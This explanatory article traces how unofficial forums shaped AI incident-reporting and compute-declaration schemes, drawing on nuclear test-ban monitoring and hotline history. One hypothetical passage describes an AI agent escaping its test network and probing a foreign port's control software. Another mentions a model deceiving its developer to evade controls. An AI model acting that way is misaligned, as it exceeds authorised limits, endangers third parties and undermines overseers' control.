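# How AI incident-reporting and compute-declaration schemes begin in unofficial forums

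## Unofficial forums and the kinds of scheme they produce

Under an AI incident-reporting scheme, someone who knows that an AI system has failed or been misused reports it to a regulator, a public database or another government. Under a compute-declaration scheme, a company or a state discloses how much computing power it holds or has used for AI. Since 2023 governments have adopted some rules of both kinds. Academics, think-tank staff, retired officials, volunteers or company employees with no authority to bind a state had often written a version first. The same had happened earlier in nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, where scientists and former officials sketched parts of the system before diplomats negotiated over them.

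### Tracks and forums

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between government representatives, who can commit their states. In Track 1.5 talks, as the United States Institute of Peace describes them, serving officials meet outside experts but take part in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 talks include no serving officials, and nothing the participants agree on is binding. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981, though people had already held such talks for decades. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) puts the typical size of a Track 2 workshop at 15 to 20 people.

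The line between Track 2 and Track 1.5 is blurry in practice. Peter Jones, a former official who has run an unofficial India–Pakistan dialogue on nuclear matters, points out in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that participants range from complete outsiders, through people very close to their governments, to officials "acting in their private capacity". Delegations at the same meeting can also differ in how close they are to their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than Americans do, and they compare this with the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet scientists were closer to their state than their American colleagues were to theirs. So a meeting may be Track 2 for one delegation and closer to Track 1.5 for the other, which affects how much a listener can read into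 a remark and how freely the speaker could make it.

Not every dialogue aims to produce a scheme. Fisher and colleagues distinguish outcome-focused dialogues, which aim at proposals that officials could adopt, from relationship-focused ones, which aim at trust and understanding. They cite a survey of more than 100 dialogue projects that USIP funded, in which a little over 30 per cent were outcome-focused and more than half were relationship-focused. A relationship-focused dialogue can succeed without producing a text.

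Track 2 dialogues are one of four kinds of unofficial forum that matter for these schemes. In a bilateral dialogue, experts from two countries meet repeatedly. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have led such talks between Chinese and American experts since 2019. Proposals from these dialogues have already survived objections from the other country's experts, which is their main advantage over papers written in one country alone.

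A research group has more freedom to propose a scheme, but less standing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Its ten authors came from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, and they could publish without the consent of any government or foreign counterpart.

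Civil-society projects typically build a reporting scheme themselves. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository collect, filter and publish submissions from the public. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) call such databases good first steps, but find that they lack support from companies and governments and often lack the details needed to learn how to prevent similar incidents.

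An industry body is an association through which companies act together, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives the economic reason why companies might need one. A firm that reveals an incident gets all the bad publicity, while everybody else shares the benefit of knowing about it, so each firm on its own has reason to stay silent. A shared channel that hides the reporting firm's name reduces the bad publicity. The four sorts also overlap. For example, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded and civil-society groups later joined, started the AI Incident Database with volunteers and contractors.

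### What an incident scheme has to specify

The idea that companies should report AI accidents becomes a scheme once someone has specified a definition, a threshold, a deadline, a recipient and rules on confidentiality.

The definition of an incident determines which events count. Wei and Heim describe a sequence that begins with a hazard (a flaw in the system), moves to a situation (the flaw meets the outside world), and ends in a near miss or a harm event. Much of the disagreement is over where in that sequence a duty to report should begin. The AI Incident Database covers any alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules and shows that a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act is mostly harm that has already happened. A narrow definition spares the regulator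 many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which established safety systems in other high-risk fields routinely collect.

A threshold sets how serious an event must be to be reportable. An early version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage. The final text adopts California's definition, which includes loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. Deadlines can vary with the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. In California, a developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

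Whether reports are open, confidential or anonymous probably matters, and the right choice depends on what the reports are for. Confidentiality can encourage people to report accidents so that others can learn from them, but holding companies to account requires names. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both aims, because firms disclose less when they expect to be fined for what they report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions one way around this from American aviation, where people who voluntarily report safety problems get limited immunity from enforcement.

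The reports described so far go from a company or a private person to an authority or a database. One government warning another is a different case. Suppose a company in San Francisco is running an AI agent through hacking exercises, and the agent gets out of the test network and spends six hours probing the control software of a container port near Shanghai. An engineer notices and shuts it down, nobody is hurt, and the port keeps operating throughout.

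The company may have to report the port episode at home, depending on how California's definition is read. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the episode falls outside that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the episode meets those conditions. The editors of the AI Incident Database use a wider definition and could list the episode as a near harm as soon as it became public. Either report would serve to establish what went wrong and whether it could happen again, and a delay of some days would do little damage.

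During the same six hours, Chinese defenders would find an intruder with an American address in the software of a major port. They would need a short message from Washington within hours, saying that the intruder was a company's runaway test and that it had stopped. A full account of the causes could wait. The message would have to reach an office that is staffed at night, and both governments may prefer to keep it private. This is incident notification, which fills in the same five blanks differently. It also depends on domestic reporting, since Washington cannot pass on what the company has not told it. A report that arrives on day 15 would meet the Californian deadline but come too late to reassure Beijing.

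When the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, the investor Stephen Wu pointed to two of these blanks. In comments in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he said the real questions are whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel.

### Declaring compute, and checking the declaration

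Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A scheme for declaring it needs a unit, a threshold and a party to make the declaration, and the choice of unit matters more than one might expect.

One can count chips, or one can count the operations that the chips perform. The usual unit for operations is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Take 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, and suppose that a training run gets 40 per cent of that peak out of them for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. The run's size is

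10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A declaration in chips describes capacity, so it would be 10,000 whether the machines ran all year or stood idle. It also goes out of date as chips get faster. A declaration in FLOP describes a particular use. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the run above would exceed it, but two separate 45-day runs on the same machines, at about 1.6 × 10^25 each, would fall under it. A threshold in FLOP therefore needs a rule on when to add runs together.

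A compute-declaration scheme also has to specify who makes the declaration. The developer knows what a training run was for. The data centre's owner knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but may know little about what the customer did with them. The state where the data centre stands knows only what it has required either of them to disclose. If the developer and the data centre are in different countries, each government may have only part of the information. As early as 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested tracking compute clusters as a topic for unofficial international dialogues, along with licences for the largest training runs and safety tests before release.

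Verification means checking whether a declaration is true and complete. It requires access (what the checker may see) and a method (how the checker reaches a verdict from it). The checker might be allowed inside a data centre, or be limited to purchase records or satellite photographs. The method might be to count chips and compare the total with sales records, or to compare declared use with the building's electricity consumption. A method is useless if it relies on access that no state will grant. A perfect count in one building can show that the declaration about that building is true, but it cannot rule out a second building that nobody declared.

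Getting access from a rival is harder than getting a declaration, because an inspector may learn more than the declaration contains. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two kinds of information that can leak even in conversation: how to build more dangerous systems, and how capable a country's or developer's systems already are. The brief recommends subjects that avoid both, including whether AI needs an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Experts can discuss the design of an inspectorate without giving much away, but actual inspections could reveal more.

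### Why officials leave the early work to outsiders

R. David Edelman, a former American official, has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks for seven years. In July 2026, Ryan Hass, a Brookings colleague who has also served in government, asked him what he would tell people who doubt that such talks can matter. Edelman's answer, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), is the clearest recent argument for such talks.

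He began with deniability. Outsiders can explore "not policies, but ideas", he said, and governments can disown whatever comes of it. This is useful when a scheme's details are still undecided. If a serving official suggests that states should notify each other of AI incidents within 24 hours, the other side and critics at home learn something about what his government would accept, and the other side may treat it as an opening bid. When the suggestion comes from a professor, both governments can see how it is received without having offered anything. USIP makes a similar point about Track 1.5, where officials can try out "trial balloon" proposals and improve them before they enter the formal process.

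Edelman also gave the reason that officials lack time. He said nobody in government can sit through a hundred hours of dialogue or write a fifty-page study of every element, so officials rely on people who can. He also noted that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came out of the private sector with considerable help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it. Much of the knowledge needed for a reporting form or a compute threshold is therefore held outside government.

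He is describing an activity he takes part in, and people in office have seen it differently. George Shultz, in his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalled that as US secretary of state he was often "somewhat leery" of Track 2. He worried that it would confuse other governments about where the United States stood, and more than once he told his officials to inform a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an initiative. Guest and colleagues likewise note that officials may take AI dialogues for unauthorised foreign policy, and that participants' careers may suffer. After he left office, Shultz came to value Track 2 as a way to explore "without committing anyone to anything". But that freedom also causes the confusion he had complained of, because a foreign government cannot easily tell whether an idea has quiet backing.

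Shultz wanted the participants to be people whom others listen to at home, and USIP finds that dialogues do best when they have some connection to official policymaking. Yet the closer participants are to their government, the less plausibly it can disown them. Deniability also explains less of the outsiders' role outside diplomacy. A public database of AI failures doesn't commit any state or embarrass any negotiator. Outsiders' advantage there is that they have the time and expertise and don't need to wait for a government to ask.

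### From proposal to use

The passage of a scheme from outsiders to officials breaks down into six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone outside government describes the scheme | A dated paper, speech or meeting record |
| Joint drafting | People from different countries or organisations work out a common text | Successive drafts, a joint statement |
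| Technical trial | Someone tests whether the scheme works | A pilot database, an exercise, a set of measurements |
| Official interest | Officials ask for briefings, cite the work or join the talks | Citations, invitations, hearings |
| Adoption | A government binds itself or its companies, or makes a formal promise | A law, a treaty, an agreed statement |
| Use | Someone files a report, sends a notification or makes a declaration | The filings and messages themselves |

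Schemes skip stages and go through them out of order. Volunteers were adding incidents to the AI Incident Database before any legislature had voted on a reporting law. Governments may also adopt a scheme without using it. For example, two governments can announce a hotline and never send a message over it.

Transfer, the movement of an idea or a text from an unofficial forum into an official process, can happen at several of these points. According to USIP, the routes include confidential briefings and memos, as well as speeches, op-eds and interviews that reach officials through the public. Scholars have also studied which conditions make transfer likely.

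To judge what an unofficial forum contributed to an official scheme, one has to ask what was passed on, who passed it on, and what would probably have happened without the forum. The forum may have supplied a whole text, a single number, a measuring technique or only the idea that such a scheme is possible, and it deserves more credit for some of these than for others. The person who passed it on had often changed jobs or taken part in both the forum and the official discussions.

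What would have happened without the unofficial forums is the hardest to establish, and similarity between texts is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a definition of an AI incident that names harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property or the environment. The EU's definition of a serious incident, in a law of the same year, lists nearly the same four items in the same order. Either one text borrowed from the other or both drew on an older model, but we cannot tell which from the wording alone. Better evidence comes from the dates of drafts, officials' accounts of what they had read, and whether a ministry was already working on the same idea when the outsiders' paper reached it.

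## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, 1958 to 1996

Seismometers thousands of kilometres away record both underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes, so a treaty that bans all nuclear tests needs a way to tell them apart. Scientists worked on the problem for almost forty years, in government delegations, at private conferences and, in the 1980s, in a joint project between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Advocates of unofficial diplomacy, such as British Pugwash, often cite this history. The letters and drafts of the time support a smaller claim than the one British Pugwash (2025) repeats, which is that the Pugwash Conferences, a series of private meetings of scientists, laid the foundations for the partial test ban of 1963.

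### Why inspection became the point of dispute

In the late 1950s seismologists had one accepted method for telling an explosion from an earthquake, called "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so when the fastest seismic wave (the P-wave) arrives, the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground should first move down. But the ground is never completely still, and a weak P-wave often emerges from the background noise so gradually that nobody can see which way the ground moved first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, call the method very unreliable in retrospect.

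If seismograms could not identify an event, inspectors had to visit the site. The United States wanted on-site inspections because it feared that a closed society could test in secret, while the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The number of foreign teams that would have to enter the country each year depended on how many events the seismometers left unidentified, so a technical estimate directly affected the most sensitive political question in the talks.

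### The official experts, 1958 and 1959

Work on a monitoring system began in an official forum. President Eisenhower wanted technical talks before political ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that experts could not settle a political matter, but gave way in May 1958. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with delegations from four Western and four Eastern countries. The delegates had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

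The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, and both sides agreed to recommend a system similar to his. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts expected such a system to identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton events and to locate them within about five miles. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. The conference did not settle whether every such event would lead to an inspection, as the Western experts wanted, or whether a commission would decide case by case, with a veto for each member, as the Soviets wanted.

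American underground tests in October 1958 then produced new data, which suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 to examine the results. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, went through the verbatim records and found them disagreeing about instruments, about which readings to discard and about how to fit a line through the rest. With M for seismic magnitude and Y for the explosion's yield in kilotons, the two fits were:

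American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons the two lines give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton, where log Y is zero, they give 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the lower figure means a small explosion could be hidden among far more earthquakes. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year, and the Soviets, in their final report, estimated 3,000.

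Each scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. Barth found no sign that either side was arguing in bad faith. There was so little data that it fit both interpretations, and the meeting ended without a joint conclusion.

### Pugwash and the sealed stations

An American government panel considered unmanned monitoring stations three years before the idea came up at a Pugwash conference. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) met that January to look for ways to improve the Geneva system without adding manned posts. According to Richards and Zavales, the panel recommended in March that unmanned stations be placed 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, and predicted that they could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events.

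The Pugwash conferences grew out of a statement against nuclear weapons, signed by eleven eminent scientists including Albert Einstein, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London in July 1955. The statement called on scientists to meet, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them did so in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the expense of the businessman Cyrus Eaton. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, one or two invitation-only conferences a year followed, and participants tried to pass ideas discreetly to their governments through political contacts. Pugwash later took up missile defence and chemical weapons too, and in 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, its first secretary-general.

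The participants were outside government but often had close ties to it. A 1959 letterhead of the Pugwash Continuing Committee, which ran the conferences, lists the British geophysicist Edward Bullard and E. K. Fedorov, who had led the Soviet delegation at Geneva the summer before. American and British organisers looked for Western participants with establishment ties, partly to answer the charge that Pugwash was a communist front.

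The tenth Pugwash conference, held in London in September 1962, was unusually large, with about 200 people. The physicist Freeman Dyson reported in *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) that everyone who had also attended the smaller Cambridge meeting the week before thought Cambridge more useful. Yet the London meeting produced the proposal for which Pugwash is best known in this field. Three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement outlining a large system of automatic seismic stations in sealed cases, soon nicknamed "black boxes". An international authority would check the boxes from time to time and analyse their records. According to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1962), the aim was to supply so much data that the control commission would need to request "very few on-site inspections".

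Western experts had objected in 1958 that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own seismometers. The sealed, tamper-proof box would remove that worry without stationing foreigners on Soviet soil. Most of the engineering was old, and the same newsletter noted that American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned posts and inspectors. The London statement added three Soviet signatures and the suggestion that the boxes could do much of the inspectors' work.

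### What the two leaders made of it

The idea reached Khrushchev within three weeks. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a letter of 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) wrote that the Soviet Union could accept automatic stations near the borders of nuclear states, and two or three on the territory of each. He credited the suggestion to Bullard and to Penney, who had designed the official compromise of 1958. He also noted that prominent American scientists had approved it, and concluded that "the scientists are already in agreement".

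In a White House recording from the next day, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition), Kennedy complained that Khrushchev's accompanying offer, a pause in underground testing while talks continued, would be unpoliced. His adviser Llewellyn Thompson asked whether the automatic stations might change that. In the official reply sent on 8 October, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the suggestions interesting but said his scientists wanted many more stations than two or three, plus a modest number of inspections.

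The September letter shows that Khrushchev had taken up the idea of the stations before the Cuban missile crisis of late October. Histories often date the Soviet interest to the weeks after the crisis, and Richards and Zavales tell it in that order. The crisis may have made both leaders keener on an agreement, but it cannot explain why this particular idea appealed to Moscow. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet government had resisted inspectors for years, and the stations were a substitute that Americans had put their names to.

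The American signatures on the proposal caused confusion about whether it was official. On 19 December Khrushchev offered three sites for stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963) had to explain in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (dated 28 December and released the next month), that the American signatories had not spoken for the government or discussed the proposal with responsible officials, and that "none were seismologists". Kennedy had heard that the proposal was Soviet, while Khrushchev had called it British. George Shultz later complained of this kind of confusion, in which a foreign government mistakes a private remark for a quiet official signal.

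Kennedy's technical objection was that all three Soviet sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help to detect events, but would do less to identify which were earthquakes, and this identification would reduce the need for inspections. Khrushchev agreed on 7 January to move two of the sites. In four months, the idea had gone from a private statement to bargaining between governments over specific sites.

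The boxes did not settle the disagreement over inspections. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the Commons in November that sealed instruments might reduce the number of unidentified events but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, 1962). Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four, and felt that he had already met the American position. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten.

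Neither side based its proposed number of inspections on seismic data alone. In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 per cent of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, which it estimated would mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By 1962 better earthquake data had cut the estimate to 10 to 15 such events a year. Thirty per cent of that is three to five, quite close to what Khrushchev was offering. The comparison is a little unfair, since by then Washington had dropped the magnitude threshold and also had to consider smaller events. The State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* records the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov rejecting any scientific basis for the number of inspections.

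### A treaty without the boxes

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It provided for no stations, inspectors or control organisation because each side assumed it could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The negotiators in Moscow worked from a draft based on a partial ban that the United States and Britain had proposed on 27 August 1962, a week before the London conference opened. That proposal already had no control system, so the treaty's basic design is older than the statement on sealed stations.

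Several other causes more plausibly explain the partial test ban of 1963. Radioactive fallout had risen sharply after the tests of 1961 and 1962, alarming the public. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. In July 1963 Khrushchev stopped insisting that a partial ban come with a pause in underground tests, and American officials accepted the next day. Richards and Zavales also doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

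Some historians rate Pugwash's part higher. Kraft and Sachse quote an article by Barth, published after the one on the 1959 talks, that praises the conferences as a source of new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially on the 1963 treaty. They also caution that historians still understand only part of how Pugwash worked. The conferences may well have mattered because participants got to know and learn from one another, which leaves fewer traces than a proposal does. The record shows fairly clearly that Pugwash brought the idea of sealed stations into the negotiations, but that the idea did not settle the dispute it was meant to resolve.

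Better seismology did not bring a complete ban either. In the early 1960s researchers, many of them at Columbia University, found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions whose body waves (the ones that travel through the Earth's interior) are equally strong. Seismologists could therefore compare the two magnitudes to identify events for which first motion was useless. Most of the money came from government. Pentagon funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold and paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Outsiders helped spread the results. Delegates at the UN General Assembly welcomed a summary of a monitoring study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

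The old estimates were badly wrong. In 1959 an air force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the figure was about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. Governments still went on testing underground for another quarter of a century, which suggests that technical doubt was not the main obstacle to a ban.

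### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, arguing among other things that nobody could verify one. The Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped testing in August 1985 and was urging Washington to do the same. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Nevada site. By July American university seismologists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan.

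The NRDC built the seismic stations that Pugwash had proposed. Its partner, the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was an official state institution, and Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy vice-president who arranged the agreement, advised Gorbachev on science. Americans could not have set up equipment near a secret nuclear site without permission from the Soviet leadership. The US government let the American scientists go but restricted their Soviet colleagues' visits to the Nevada sites.

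The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes and, in September 1987, chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes that the partners set off for calibration. The readings showed that high-frequency waves travel well through the hard old rock of Kazakhstan, which makes small explosions there easier to detect. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests, so the project showed more about gaining access to Soviet territory than about detecting nuclear tests.

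In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The experiment addressed a different problem, how to measure the size of large tests. A 1974 treaty had set a limit of 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded it. Some of the suspicion arose because, owing to differences in geology, an explosion of a given size produces a higher seismic magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. Using the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two sites, a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would estimate the yield at roughly 470 kilotons and report a gross violation. Measuring one Soviet explosion at close range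 would help correct the conversion from magnitude to yield.

The NRDC project probably made it easier for Soviet officials to open Semipalatinsk, but Reagan and Gorbachev were already moving towards letting each other's experts in, for reasons of their own. Supporters of the project say it led to the official 1988 experiment by breaking the taboo on foreign scientists near Soviet test sites. That is plausible, and it fits the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's wider argument in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that transnational groups of scientists and physicians gained real influence on Soviet leaders. However, Gorbachev had publicly offered on-site verification in January 1986. In March, two months before the NRDC agreement, Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada to watch a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that infers an explosion's yield from how fast its shock wave crushes a buried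 cable. The 1988 experiment used the same method.

### Experts without a mandate

The design of the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty owes most to the Group of Scientific Experts, which was official from the start. The Geneva disarmament committee set it up in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could exchange seismic data, and governments appointed its members. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and its terms of reference excluded the question of whether a network would be good enough to verify a ban. That question had divided scientists in 1959, and answering it requires a political judgement about how much certainty is enough. Excluding it allowed the group to get on with the technical work.

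The Group of Scientific Experts ran three trials. In 1984 more than thirty countries exchanged measurements, such as the arrival times and sizes of waves, over the weather services' telegraph circuits. In 1991 they sent whole recordings to four experimental data centres. In the third trial, which began in January 1995, a main set of stations transmitted continuously to a single centre near Washington, and a larger set supplied recordings on request.

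Formal negotiations had opened in Geneva a year earlier, in January 1994, and the treaty's monitoring system has the same layout as the third trial. Its 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously to an International Data Centre, now in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations send data on request. The total, 170, happens to match the upper end of Penney's range in 1958. The primary stations alone can locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, which is better than planners in 1960 expected from all 170 stations of the Geneva system. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva system, if built, would also have beaten that expectation and reached about magnitude 3.

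The group had been exchanging data for ten years when the negotiations opened. They opened only after the Cold War had ended and the United States had changed its position on a complete ban. The group's work did not cause the negotiations, but once governments wanted a treaty, it gave negotiators a tested network to copy. Without the trials, they would have had to design one in two and a half years or postpone the design until after signature.

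The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 settled the 1958 dispute over who may order an inspection by requiring a vote. At least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection, so no single state can veto one and no seismic reading triggers one automatically. No state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which it has not yet done. The treaty's monitoring stations are already running, and they detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

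## Hotlines and accident notification between nuclear states

A notification arrangement is designed for governments that want to be believed, whereas a test ban has to work even when a government cheats. Notification therefore needs no inspectors, only a timely message to someone who can act on it. Between 1963 and 1987 nuclear states agreed on three such arrangements: a hotline between the American and Soviet leaders, a convention on nuclear accidents, and a pair of message centres in Washington and Moscow. Private citizens and think tanks had some part in the hotline and the centres, but the convention grew out of guidelines written by experts whom governments had sent.

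| Arrangement | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Does the duty bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, which the text does not define | Whatever the sender chooses | None for sending; prompt delivery on arrival | The other head of government | Yes for keeping the line open; no duty to use it |
| Launch notices through the centres, from 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile | Date, launch area, impact area | At least 24 hours before launch | The other country's centre | Yes |
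| Accident guidelines, 1985 | A possible or actual radioactive release that might cross a border and affect safety there | Facility, time, type of accident, the release, weather, protective measures | "Forthwith" | Authorities in neighbouring states | No |
| Accident convention, 1986 | A release that has happened or is likely, with the same two conditions | Much the same, plus the cause | "Forthwith" | States that the accident may affect, and the IAEA | Yes for listed facilities; voluntary for weapons |

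### The hotline

By 1962 several people had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and it is hard to say which of them mattered. One was Thomas Schelling, a Harvard professor who had worked on nuclear war policy for the Defense Department. He credited *Red Alert*, Peter George's 1958 novel about accidental nuclear war, with making governments see that such a line would be useful. Jess Gorkin, who edited the Sunday newspaper magazine Parade, addressed an open letter on accidental war to Eisenhower and Khrushchev on 20 March 1960. According to This Day in Quotes, a website on the origins of sayings, he also generally gets credit for the name "hot line". By most accounts, the physicist Leo Szilard raised the idea with Khrushchev when they met in New York in October 1960.

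Officials had also considered a hotline before the Cuban missile crisis. EBSCO, a reference publisher, mentions a Soviet proposal for better communications from nearly a decade before the agreement. Miller's (2024) history of nuclear hotlines dates an unsuccessful attempt to 1958. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* reports that an American presidential task force recommended a link in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved it.

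During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed more than 12 hours to process one message from Khrushchev (Maranzani 2013, *In Case of Emergency*). By the time they had decoded his first settlement offer, he had sent a harsher one. According to IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, he did so because he believed Washington had ignored the first, though he may simply have decided to ask for more. Either way, the delay hurt the two leaders themselves, who could overrule their departments.

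The United States submitted a proposal to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis ended. The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum establishing the hotline on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. In the same months, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on inspections for a test ban. The hotline was much easier to agree on because it did not put foreigners on either country's territory or limit any weapons.

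The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) requires each government to keep its end of the link working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it doesn't require either government to send any. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the American view that leaders should generally keep the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

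The private proposals probably helped make the hotline familiar, but it is much less clear whether any of them shaped the American paper of December 1962. Schelling's is perhaps the most likely to have done so, because he had worked both inside and outside the government. Gorkin reached millions of newspaper readers, which helps make an idea respectable, but officials had already seen the idea and turned it down in 1961.

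The first hotline was a teletype, which printed text. Washington tested it by sending the sentence about the quick brown fox, and Moscow replied with a description of the sun setting over the city. Leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war. Later agreements added satellite links and a fax machine.

### Message centres in Washington and Moscow

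A hotline between leaders is of little use when an event is too small to take to a president but the other side's military could still misread it. In 1982 the senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" in both capitals for such events. They could press the president but had no power to negotiate with Moscow. Their Working Group on Nuclear Risk Reduction included outside specialists such as Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the group's 1983 interim report called for a round-the-clock watch on events that might lead to a nuclear incident, close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism, and continuing discussion of doctrines and forces.

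Two studies are reputed to be sources of the centres, but their dates suggest that neither was the origin. William Ury and Richard Smoke's *Beyond the Hotline*, a report to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, came out in 1984, two years after the senators' proposal. Blechman and Krepon's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, followed in 1986. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, this second study gained the support of Nunn and Warner, who then helped convince the Reagan administration. But by 1986 the senators had been promoting the idea for four years, and Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed, at Geneva in November 1985, to have experts explore it. Outsiders may well have shared their thinking with the senators before publishing, but the two studies more likely worked out the details of a plan that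 had already been proposed.

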